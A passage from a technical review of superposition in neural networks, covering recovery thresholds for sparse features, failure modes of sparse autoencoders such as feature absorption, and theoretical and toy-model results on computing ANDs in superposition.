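As width falls below m*, the network drops more features, but the ones it keeps stay equally close to the recovery limit and are about as easy to read. A decoder that works at m* should therefore also read the stored features in narrower networks, though no decoder can recover the dropped ones. A decoder that needs twice as much width should fail at m* and start working only near 2m*, even though the network represents every feature throughout that range.

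The critical width depends on how much the strengths of active features vary. Without noise, changing those strengths would not move the basis pursuit limit, because whether basis pursuit succeeds with a given W depends only on which features are active and on their signs.

### When the directions are unknown

Someone interpreting a language model has to infer the directions from activation vectors. Whether the data determine them is a question of identifiability. Without further assumptions they do not, because for any invertible matrix A,

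Wx = (WA)(A⁻¹x)

Suppose a network's activations are Wx, where the columns of W are the true feature directions and x contains the feature values. For any invertible matrix A, the directions in WA with the values A⁻¹x produce exactly the same activations. Sparsity can distinguish the true directions from these alternatives, because most choices of A turn a few active features into many. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the directions. The order and scale of the features remain arbitrary, but this matters little.

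Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine identifiability and compressed sensing in a three-step argument for why interpretability could work:

1. Identifiability theory shows that networks trained for classification can recover the hidden variables behind their data, up to a linear mixing.
2. Sparse coding undoes the mixing, with guarantees from compressed sensing.
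3. Tests of human understanding check the result, because nobody has the true features to compare it with.

There is a gap between the first two steps. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a preprint that sets out the same framework, Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, whereas superposition involves fewer dimensions. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the data arise in a particular way.

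The second step is also incomplete, because compressed sensing assumes the directions are known. Sparse coding has to estimate both the directions and the values, usually by fixing one while improving the other, and it can get stuck in a poor solution.

The third step gives only indirect evidence. In one common test, people try to spot the intruder in a list of words that otherwise all activate the same feature. The preprint reviews an experiment in which precision rose from 46% for conventional word vectors to 92% for sparse ones. But the right answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems.

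Sparsity can also favour the wrong directions, as in the simplest form of feature absorption. Suppose feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "poodle", so feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does, and each is either on or off. The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ for poodles and w₁ for other dogs. A dictionary containing w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only one active direction for any dog, whereas the true dictionary needs two for poodles. Searching for the sparsest explanation therefore yields the false dictionary, however much data is available.

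There is a more general negative result for SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) derived the best possible SAE solutions in closed form for certain regimes and found that they recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Better training would not remove the problem in those regimes, because the result already describes the best possible SAEs.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much knowing the directions helps by running the same iterative sparse decoder with the true directions and with directions learned from the data. With the true directions, the correlation between recovered and true feature values stayed at 0.95 or higher for n from 50 to 10,000. With learned directions, it fell to about 0.3 at n = 10,000. Recovery with known directions should have become easier as n increased, because the width grew in proportion to n while k stayed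 the same.

More data solved the problem in a small case. With 100 features, 10 active at once and a width of 47, the correlation for learned directions rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once the training set reached 1,000 examples. That width was barely enough for the decoder, since 2k log(n/k) is about 46. In the larger cases, the decoder failed despite ample width because most of the learned directions were wrong.

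## Do sparse autoencoders fail at a threshold?

A decoder given the feature directions fails abruptly below a certain width. An SAE also has to find the directions, and experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that this can be the harder part. Synthetic activations offer the easiest test of whether SAEs fail abruptly too, because the experimenter knows the true features and can count how many the SAE has found.

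### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

As in the dog and poodle example, suppose a layer stores "animal" along w₁ and "dog" along w₂. The two directions are at right angles, and both features have strength 1. For a dog, an SAE's coefficients add up to 2 if it has learned the true directions, but to 1 if it has learned w₁ and w₁ + w₂. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the usual sparsity penalty, which is proportional to this sum, favours the false directions.

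Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The SAE's "animal" direction responds to cats, horses and birds but not to dogs. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate it most strongly could easily miss this.

Absorption can also be partial. Let the SAE read "animal" along w₁ − δw₂ and "dog" along w₂, and let it write its output along w₁ and w₂ + δw₁. Setting δ = 0 gives the true features and δ = 1 gives full absorption. For a dog, the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is w₁ + w₂ whatever δ is. The average of the summed coefficients is

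P(dog) × (2 − δ) + P(animal other than a dog)

This falls steadily as δ grows, for any penalty strength and however rare dogs are, so the incentive has no threshold. Many SAEs keep their learned directions at length 1, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the sum for a dog still falls from 2 to √2. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only this family of solutions, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features.

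Chanin and colleagues tested the idea with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four learned directions recovered them all. They then made one rare feature fire only when a common one did, keeping the rare feature's overall rate the same. The SAE absorbed the common feature into the rare one's direction but still recovered the other two perfectly.

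A Matryoshka SAE can prevent this. It is also trained to reconstruct its input from smaller subsets of its directions, which helps keep general features separate. In a toy model with parent and child features, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a standard SAE absorbed the parents while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features.

### Two predictions of a sharp change

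A threshold does appear in a calculation where the SAE has to choose between two complete strategies. *HiPACE* considers a family of child features with directions v + αrᵢ, where v is a shared parent direction, the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α sets how much the children differ. The penalty is λ for each active direction, whatever its coefficient. With k children active, representing each child separately costs λk and leaves no error. Using v alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

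λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and approaches α² as k grows. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, but here the parent absorbs the children, whereas in the animal and dog example the general feature is missing on some inputs.

The formula came within 5.3% of the observed switch in all 30 synthetic settings. But that check compared the losses of the same two strategies on sampled data, so it mainly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on 16 of the settings matched the prediction in 12. In the other four, they learned the parent along with the children's individual parts, which is neither of the two strategies.

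The second prediction comes from a collection of open problems that Levine (2026) introduces in *Math for AI Safety*. The collection includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best sparse dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. If SAEs with many features behave the same way, they should recover the true features when few are nested and merge more of them as nesting increases. Problem MAIS-O43 specifies an experiment to map where SAEs change from recovering features to merging them.

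### Neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia carried out part of this experiment in 2026. The data have n = 256 features with random directions in a layer of width m = 64. Each feature fires with probability 1/32, so about 8 are active at once, each at a strength between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs, the second feature can fire only when the first does.

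The SAE is standard, with a ReLU and a penalty of λ times the sum of the coefficients. The full grid has 11 levels of nesting, 5 values of λ and 3 SAE sizes (128, 256 or 512 learned directions), which makes 165 settings. Each setting needs 20 runs from different random starting weights.

The problem sets strict definitions for the outcomes:

- **Recovery:** every true feature has its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95.
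- **Merge:** a learned direction is very close to a positive combination of two features, but its cosine with each is at most 0.9.
- **Split:** two or more learned directions have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature.

The prescribed training method uses all 262,144 examples at every step and takes at least ten hours per setting. Plascencia therefore ran ten of the settings, for 200 runs in total. None of the runs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Across all of them, only 215 of a possible 51,200 features had a match, or 0.42%. These are the averages for seven of the settings:

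| Pairs nested | λ | Learned directions | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Active directions, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 15× |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 20× |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 28× |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 19× |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15 | 13× |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 13× |
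| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 10× |

The last column compares the share of learned directions that are active with the share of true features that are active. 256 random directions would have a median best cosine of about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the features. They also reconstructed the activation vectors almost perfectly, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the average squared length. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, poor alignment and dense coefficients a diffuse phase.

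The density helps explain how the reconstruction could be so good. The SAEs had between 75 and 123 directions active on an average input, counting even minute coefficients. In a 64-dimensional space, 64 independent directions are enough to reproduce any vector exactly, even if they are unrelated to the true features.

Plascencia checked the two most obvious technical explanations in the setting with the best alignment. Doubling the length of training raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to small random batches, the usual way to train SAEs, gave 0.739 and was about 64 times faster. That speed let Plascencia cover the whole grid with another 3,300 runs, which again produced no recoveries and no merges. A third of these runs could not have recovered everything, because their SAEs had only 128 directions for 256 features. In the best setting, an average of 4.6% of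 features had a match.

The experiment was designed to test nesting, but the level of nesting made little difference. However, nesting a feature also reduces its firing probability from 1/32 to 1/1,024. With every pair nested, only about four features are active at once, so the effects of nesting and of having fewer active features could be cancelling each other out. The lack of merges also doesn't show that nesting is harmless, because a merged direction has to line up with a combination of two features, and most of these SAEs' directions did not line up closely with even one.

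### Was the information there?

With 8 of 256 features active, k log(n/k) is about 28, well below the width of 64, but this estimate omits a constant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed the change near 2k log(n/k), which is about 55 here and leaves little margin for the many inputs with more than 8 active features. The exact Donoho–Tanner curve is more favourable. For random directions at this size, it allows about 17 active features, and well under 1% of inputs have more. A sparse optimiser that knew the directions should therefore be able to recover the active features of nearly every input.

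An SAE's encoder is much weaker than that because it has only one linear step followed by a ReLU. If it reads each feature along its true direction, the interference has a variance of about 8 × (7/3)/64, where 7/3 is the mean squared strength of an active feature. That gives a standard deviation of about 0.54, while active features have strengths of only 1 to 2. With a cut-off at 1, about eight inactive features would pass on a typical input, as many as are active, and the encoder would miss about a fifth of the active ones. It could not produce an accurate sparse code even if training had found every direction.

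This makes the dense codes less surprising. Extra coefficients can correct the encoder's errors, and a small penalty does little to discourage them. So the failure is probably due to the SAE and its training rather than missing information, though Plascencia has not yet compared the SAEs with a decoder that solves for the coefficients exactly. The theorem about merging also assumes exact coefficients, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trained SAEs missed the minimum of their loss.

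### SAEs that do recover the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used data that look harder. They stored 3,200 features with random directions in a layer of width 100, with about 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 learned directions and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

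The results depended heavily on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients on every input, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number kept across a batch of inputs, recovered 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activation vectors.

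| Experiment | Width | k log(n/k) | SAE | Required cosine | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, independent features | 50 | 1 | Standard | Near-exact match observed | All 4 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 101 | TopK | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 101 | BatchTopK | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Plascencia | 64 | 28 or less | Standard | 0.95 | At most 4.6% |

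Sparsity can explain the success with four features, since less than one is active on average, but it cannot explain the other results. The TopK SAE succeeded at a width of 100. At that width, a sparse optimiser given the directions would fail on a typical input, because the Donoho–Tanner boundary for 20 active features out of 3,200 is at a greater width. Finding the directions evidently doesn't require identifying the active features correctly in every input, since each feature appears in many inputs and errors caused by other features can average out. The recovery threshold for known directions therefore does not predict when an SAE will find them.

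The success criterion explains only part of the difference. A cosine of 0.8 is easier to reach than 0.95, and Plascencia also required a separate learned direction for each feature. But the median best cosine was below 0.8 in all ten main settings, so fewer than half of the features would typically pass the easier test.

The type of SAE is therefore the most likely reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active directions leaves less room for alternative solutions. The standard SAE has no such limit and can settle on a dense code. BatchTopK's failure is harder to explain, because it had the same average number of active directions as TopK. Training a TopK SAE on Plascencia's data would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

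### How many directions the SAE may use

Bal varied the limit, using activations from the toy autoencoder with 8 dimensions, which had stored 22 of its 32 features. Each SAE had 128 learned directions, and a feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with any of them was at least 0.90.

| Coefficients kept by TopK | Stored features recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
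| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |

As the limit loosened, reconstruction improved but the SAE recovered fewer features. A set of 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would match about 11% of the features by chance, so at 13 coefficients the SAE did no better than chance. Standard SAEs showed a similar trend, recovering 77% of the features with about 4 directions active and 15% with about 15.

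The decline spans several values of the limit and begins before the limit reaches the width of 8. These figures are averages over three random seeds, but they may not be stable. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, the one that kept 13 coefficients recovered 18 of the 22 features. Bal attributes the change to training reaching different weights, but it is much larger than the spread between the original seeds. Retraining did reproduce the perfect result at 4 coefficients.

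Even in that SAE, two of the 22 features had a matching direction with a cosine above 0.999 that never became active when the feature was present. The toy autoencoder had stored each of these features in an opposed pair. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and since its coefficients cannot be negative, that direction responded to only one member. Ignoring the sign of the cosine made it look as if the SAE had recovered both. A monitor that relied on these directions would have missed the two features.

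### Right directions, wrong values

Opposed pairs are also central to the theory in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They analyse an SAE that uses the same weights for reading and writing, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. If the network has stored its features in opposed pairs or polygons, they conclude that a best solution is to use the true feature directions, in some order. The SAE's coefficients are then

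ReLU(WᵀWx)

which is the toy autoencoder's own readout without the bias. The directions are correct, but the coefficients are often wrong. Take one feature with its own dimension and two in an opposed pair, with true values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The readout gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has vanished.

These errors disappear when no more than one feature is active at a time, which is why Cui and colleagues find full recovery only as the firing probability p approaches zero. In an opposed pair of independent features, an active feature's partner is also active with probability p, so the share of the feature's readings that are wrong shrinks in proportion to p, and there is no critical sparsity at which full recovery begins.

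Cui and colleagues also argue that for extremely sparse features the true directions are the only optimal solution, but this cannot hold with a plain ReLU when n is at least 2m. An SAE can instead learn two opposite directions along each of the layer's m axes. Since ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h, it then reconstructs every activation vector exactly, at any sparsity, without finding any of the features. Any set of perpendicular axes works equally well. Something else has to rule out these solutions, such as a strict limit on how many directions can be active at once.

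Their experiment used 200 features, a layer of width 20 and an SAE with 200 learned directions. They measured how many true features, on average, activated the same learned direction. This number fell clearly as the features became sparser, which is consistent with gradual improvement. But it measures how selective the directions are, not how many features the SAE recovered.

### Unequal features and varying superposition

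Korznikov and colleagues also tested features with very unequal firing probabilities, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of them, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the SAEs had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the cutoff would have been about one firing in 1,100 inputs for TopK and about one in 35 for the others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reflect the difference in recovery.

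A cut-off may therefore be easiest to find in frequency. But it would apply to each feature separately, so the total number of features recovered would change gradually as the SAE or the data changed.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, with 16,384 features in a layer of width 768 and about 34 active at once. The features differ in frequency, some fire together, and many belong to parent-child families. The SAEs have only 4,096 learned directions, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than there are features.

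No SAE came close to a perfect score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each learned direction on how well its activity matched that of the closest true feature. They used F1, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The information was therefore available even to a linear decoder, but the SAEs did not fully use it.

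Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the layer width from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features, so the feature directions overlapped more in narrower layers. For most designs, explained variance fell as overlap increased. The exception was Matching Pursuit, which picks its active directions one at a time and subtracts each from the input before choosing the next. Its reconstructions improved as overlap increased, but its directions and F1 scores got worse. It used the overlaps to fit the activation vectors without finding the features. The range of widths includes 2k log(n/k), which is about 420 here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no sudden failure at any width.

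Whether a failure looks sharp also depends on the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data and separately measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones and whether they are active on the right inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the two scores peak at different numbers of active directions. An SAE can therefore improve on one score while getting worse on the other, with no single point at which it starts to fail.

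### Sharp or gradual?

Current evidence suggests that SAEs fail gradually as the number of directions they may use and the sparsity of the features change. No threshold in width has been demonstrated. Nesting causes absorption in small examples, but the predicted switch from recovery to merging has not appeared in a trained SAE with many features. The only abrupt contrast is between TopK and the other designs, and design is not a control parameter that varies smoothly.

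A sharp transition could still exist between the tested values. Plascencia changed λ by a factor of about three at a time, and Bal tried only four limits. The clearest test would be to keep a working TopK SAE and raise the number of active features in small steps until it fails. If the failure is a true phase transition, it should also become steeper as the number of features and the width grow together.

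## Storing features and computing with them

The toy autoencoder only copies its input, but a language model also has to compute new features from old ones. One layer might represent "the text is in French" and "the text is a recipe", while a later layer needs "the text is a French recipe", which is on only when the other two are. If features are either on or off, a single neuron can compute this AND:

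ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, far too many for each AND to have its own neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than there are neurons, by having functions of sparse features share neurons.

Errors matter more in computation than in storage because they pass through further nonlinear steps. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear reading can perfectly separate "on" from "off" for each of two features even when no additional ReLU layer makes their AND linearly separable. This can happen when the gap between the "on" and "off" readings is tiny compared with the spread within each group. They therefore require every reading to be within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1.

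### Why computing needs more width

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study networks that receive n on/off features, at most two of which are on, and output the ANDs of q chosen pairs in a chosen order. When the number of active features is fixed, storing the q answers takes a width of only order log q, so a layer of width m can store exponentially many features.

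Computing the answers takes far more, by a counting argument:

1. Fix the architecture, so that only the parameters determine which ANDs the network computes.
2. Even for one fixed set of q pairs, there are q! possible orders for the outputs. Each order is a different function and needs its own parameter setting.
3. Distinguishing q! settings takes log₂(q!) bits, which is of order q log q.
4. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has only about m² bits, up to a constant.

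So m² must be at least of order q log q, which limits q to order m²/log m. For example, specifying the order of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits. A single weight matrix with 8 bits per entry can hold that many only if m is at least about 1,520. This limit holds for any activation function because the argument doesn't depend on how the network computes.

Adler and Shavit extend the result to networks that make some mistakes. They choose a set of functions in which any two differ on more than twice the fraction of inputs that a network may get wrong. One parameter setting then cannot compute two of them within the allowed error, for the same reason that a slightly corrupted message in an error-correcting code still matches only one codeword.

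The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in the family. A particular function can need far fewer neurons, so we can't use the limit to infer how many features a given trained layer computes. A similar but slightly weaker bound holds if the network only has to produce the right set of outputs in any order, provided that q is at most half the number of possible pairs.

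Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit, using on the order of √q log q neurons and a constant number of layers. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, they assign each output a random subset of neurons and route both of its inputs to that subset. With a bias of −1, those neurons become active when both inputs are on, and averaging over them suppresses interference from other outputs. According to Shi and colleagues, allowing k active features multiplies the required width by about k2ᵏ log n, which rises steeply with k.

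### Computing every pair at once

Hänni and colleagues study a fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of features. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. They read the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both.

If both features are on, every neuron in that average outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron activates only if it is also connected to another active feature. Because few features are active and each neuron connects to few features, this happens in a small share of the neurons, and the resulting error shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

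For a fixed k, the required width grows only as a power of log n, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as √n. This is below the limit from the counting argument without contradicting it, because computing all pairs in a fixed order is only one function, so there is no family of functions to count. The roughly n²/2 readout vectors also don't count towards the width.

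These results give little guidance about practical sizes. The proof for inputs with their own neurons uses a width of order log⁸ n. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, 20 times as many, but neither number is feasible for a layer.

### An AND that is readable but unused

Hänni and colleagues prove that even without this special wiring, a linear map can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random normally distributed weights and no bias.

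To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we split the neurons by whether the two features' weights have the same or opposite signs. The readout adds the outputs of the same-sign neurons and subtracts those of the opposite-sign neurons. Suppose the weights have variance 1 and no other features are on. If only feature 1 is on, the average output is about 0.40 in both groups, so they cancel. If both features are on, the average rises to about 0.80 in the same-sign group, where the weights reinforce each other, and falls to about 0.33 in the opposite-sign group, where they partly cancel. After rescaling, the difference gives the AND.

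Nobody trained this layer to compute an AND, and no later layer uses it. A successful probe for "French recipe" therefore doesn't show that a model uses a French-recipe feature. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can find arbitrary logical combinations of features in language models. They also warn that some features found by SAEs may play no part in the model's computation. To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens later in the network.

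Small trained networks sometimes learn shared circuits. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their routing scheme in toy networks trained by gradient descent. In *Computation in superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly used a mechanism that researchers had also built by hand. But training does not always find the theoretical constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task, whereas the proofs use sparse wiring.

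### The dispute over compressed computation

Three papers on one toy model show that a loss below that of a simple baseline can also be misleading. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The inputs lay along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection added them directly to the output, so the neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

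The obvious solution gives 50 functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Its mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and seemed to treat all 100 features alike. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

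Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have typical overlaps of about 0.03, so the connection delivers each input along with small amounts of the others. The neurons have to correct for this, which makes the task equivalent to training a plain network on the target

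ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50 strongest directions of M, so the network seems to have gained by fitting the linear term. Shi and colleagues point out that these were single runs without error bars, and the full mechanism remains unknown.

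In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, leaving ReLU(x) as the only target. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. With squared error, the network learned 50 of the 100 features almost perfectly and did not learn the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best baseline without shared neurons had about 26 times the fourth-power loss of this network.

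They also worked out how the network did it. Each feature has large positive weights to 5–7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 codewords. The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the standard approximate inverse for a matrix that has no exact one. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested, which is direct evidence that the decoder uses the codewords.

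The solution is approximate. The network outputs only about 81% of an active feature's true value, which reduces the interference on the many inactive features. Its codewords resemble the random subsets used by Hänni and colleagues, but the task is different and none of their guarantees apply to it.

### The loss exponent as a control parameter

The exponent that the loss applies to each error can serve as a control parameter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the coefficient of variation of the features' squared errors (their standard deviation divided by their mean) as the order parameter. This ratio is about 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors, and 0 if all the errors are equal. They measured 0.999 at exponent 2, and between 0.028 and 0.046 at exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

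This is a large change, but the sweep included no values between 2 and 2.5, so the change could be either a jump or steep but gradual.

A smaller case suggests where to look. Take two features and one neuron, with exactly one feature active at a time, at strength 1. Let the encoder weights be cos θ and sin θ, and use the same weights to decode. At θ = 0 the network serves feature 1 and drops feature 2. At 45 degrees it outputs 1/2 for both features, whichever one is active. For exponent a, the loss summed over the two possible inputs is

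(|cos θ|ᵃ + |sin θ|ᵃ)²

At a = 2 this equals 1 for every θ, so dropping a feature and sharing the neuron give the same loss. The lowest loss is at 45 degrees for any higher exponent and at 0 or 90 degrees for any lower one. Within this family of networks, the best arrangement therefore changes abruptly at a = 2.

A similar limit applies to the network with 50 neurons. Its responses to the 100 features, taken one at a time, span at most 50 dimensions, so at least half of the total squared error must remain. Computing 50 features exactly reaches that minimum, and no code that shares neurons among features can have a lower error on such inputs. At exponent 2, the solution that training finds therefore depends on smaller effects, such as inputs with several active features.

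The trained network may still show a blurred transition. In the two-feature case, sharing lowers the loss by only about 7% at exponent 2.1, compared with 75% at exponent 4. When the difference is that small, training could settle on either solution or on something in between. Testing exponents just above 2 in finer steps, and repeating the test on larger networks, would show whether the transition sharpens with network size.

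The tie also explains why squared error leads to sharing in the toy autoencoder but not in the compressed-computation network. The autoencoder applies a ReLU to each output after decoding, which removes negative interference. In the compressed-computation network, the ReLUs come before a linear decoder, so nothing removes interference from the output. Elhage and colleagues had earlier trained a network to compute absolute values, with a ReLU on each output. According to Shi and colleagues, that network shared neurons when features were sparse, and the output ReLUs removed some of the interference.

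### How wide a layer must be for reliable ANDs

The loss-exponent sweep does not show whether computation has a sharp threshold in width, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* that it does in a simpler setting. A layer of width m stores n on/off features along random directions, with k active at once. For each pair of features, a separate unit adds their two readings and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a cut-off. The number of these output units is unlimited, and they don't count toward the width.

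The threshold follows from the most extreme readings. Interference gives each reading a standard deviation of about σ = √(k/m). Among the k active features, the largest deviation is about λ₁ = √(2 log k) standard deviations, and among the inactive ones it is about λ₀ = √(2 log n). To recover single features, the lowest active reading must exceed the highest inactive one:

1 − σλ₁ > σλ₀, which gives m > k(λ₁ + λ₀)²

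For an AND, the most dangerous wrong pair combines the highest active reading with the highest inactive one. The weakest correct pair combines the two lowest active readings. A cut-off between them exists if

2 − 2σλ₁ > 1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀), which gives m > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)²

Computing ANDs in one step takes between 1 and 4 times as much width as reading the features. A decoder that first recovers the features and then combines them needs only the width required for reading, but it uses an extra layer.

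Li and colleagues also distinguish between two standards of success. One requires all the outputs to be correct on nearly every draw of directions and active features. The other requires the average number of errors to approach zero. These are the leading-order widths for n = k⁴:

| Task | Cut-off | Requirement | Width, in units of k log k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover features | Best | Either one | 18 |
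| Compute ANDs | Best | All outputs correct | 50 |
| Compute ANDs | Best | Average errors near zero | 53 |
| Compute ANDs | 3/2 | All outputs correct | 72 |
| Compute ANDs | 3/2 | Average errors near zero | 80 |

The two standards differ because pairs share readings. One unusually high reading can cause errors in many pairs at once, so a rare draw can dominate the average. In a simulation with k = 1,024 and k⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, although the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors.

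The "two geometries" of the title describe the same effect. Each pair of one active and one inactive feature can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two features' deviations. If every pair had independent readings, the points would fill a disc. Because the pairs reuse the same readings, the points fill a rectangle inside the disc, and a cut-off that lies outside the rectangle may still cross the disc.

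The transition sharpens slowly as k grows. With n = k⁴ and a well-chosen cut-off, 99% reliability requires 2.20 times the threshold width at k = 64, 1.54 times at k = 1,024 and 1.22 times at k of about a million. With tens or hundreds of active features, even this proven phase transition would look gradual. The theorem also assumes random directions and random combinations of active features. If an adversary can choose the combination, the required width grows as k² log n, much like the worst-case limits for linear readout.

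### What storage diagrams leave out

A phase diagram for storage has axes such as sparsity, importance and width. A diagram for computation also needs axes for the target function, the loss, and the number of steps available to the network. At p = 0.02 with equally important features, two features stored in one dimension fall deep in the sharing region of the storage diagram. But at the same sparsity, the compressed-computation network trained with squared error dropped half its features.

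The critical width also rises when a network must compute with features as well as store them. With 10,000 features and 50 active at once, the simple formula of Guo and colleagues puts the critical width for storage at about 265. For the same numbers of on/off features, the finite-size formulas of Li and colleagues put the transition at about 1,700 for recovering every feature and about 4,900 for computing every AND in one step. The comparison is rough, because a low average loss is an easier standard than no errors, and a trained network could arrange its directions better than chance. But a storage diagram would label all of these widths "full representation", even those too small for one more layer to combine the features reliably.

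## What has been measured in language models

Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model, so researchers can look for a transition only through its side effects. The toy models suggest three:

- Feature directions fall into two groups by length, one of them near zero, and the short group disappears as width grows.
- The loss bends. It depends only weakly on width below the critical width and falls roughly as 1/m above it.
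- The share of features that a decoder recovers changes abruptly.

Checking the lengths requires knowing the feature directions, checking for a bend requires models that differ almost only in width, and checking recovery requires a way to tell whether a recovered feature is real. These are rarely available for language models, so the studies rely on substitutes.

### Tokens as features

The output head, the last matrix in a language model, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of its vector with the final activation vector. Liu and colleagues treat the tokens as the features and these vectors as their directions, which gives a complete list of features for this part of the model. The number of features n is then the vocabulary size, typically 50,000 or more.

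The prediction comes from toy autoencoders with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. Adjusting weight decay could push a network into either of two regimes. In weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest, so nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−ε), with ε above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features and the loss both shrink as m^(−(ε−1)). In strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, and so does the loss, unless the frequencies fall off very steeply (ε above about 1.5). For three quite different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents in this regime were 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01.

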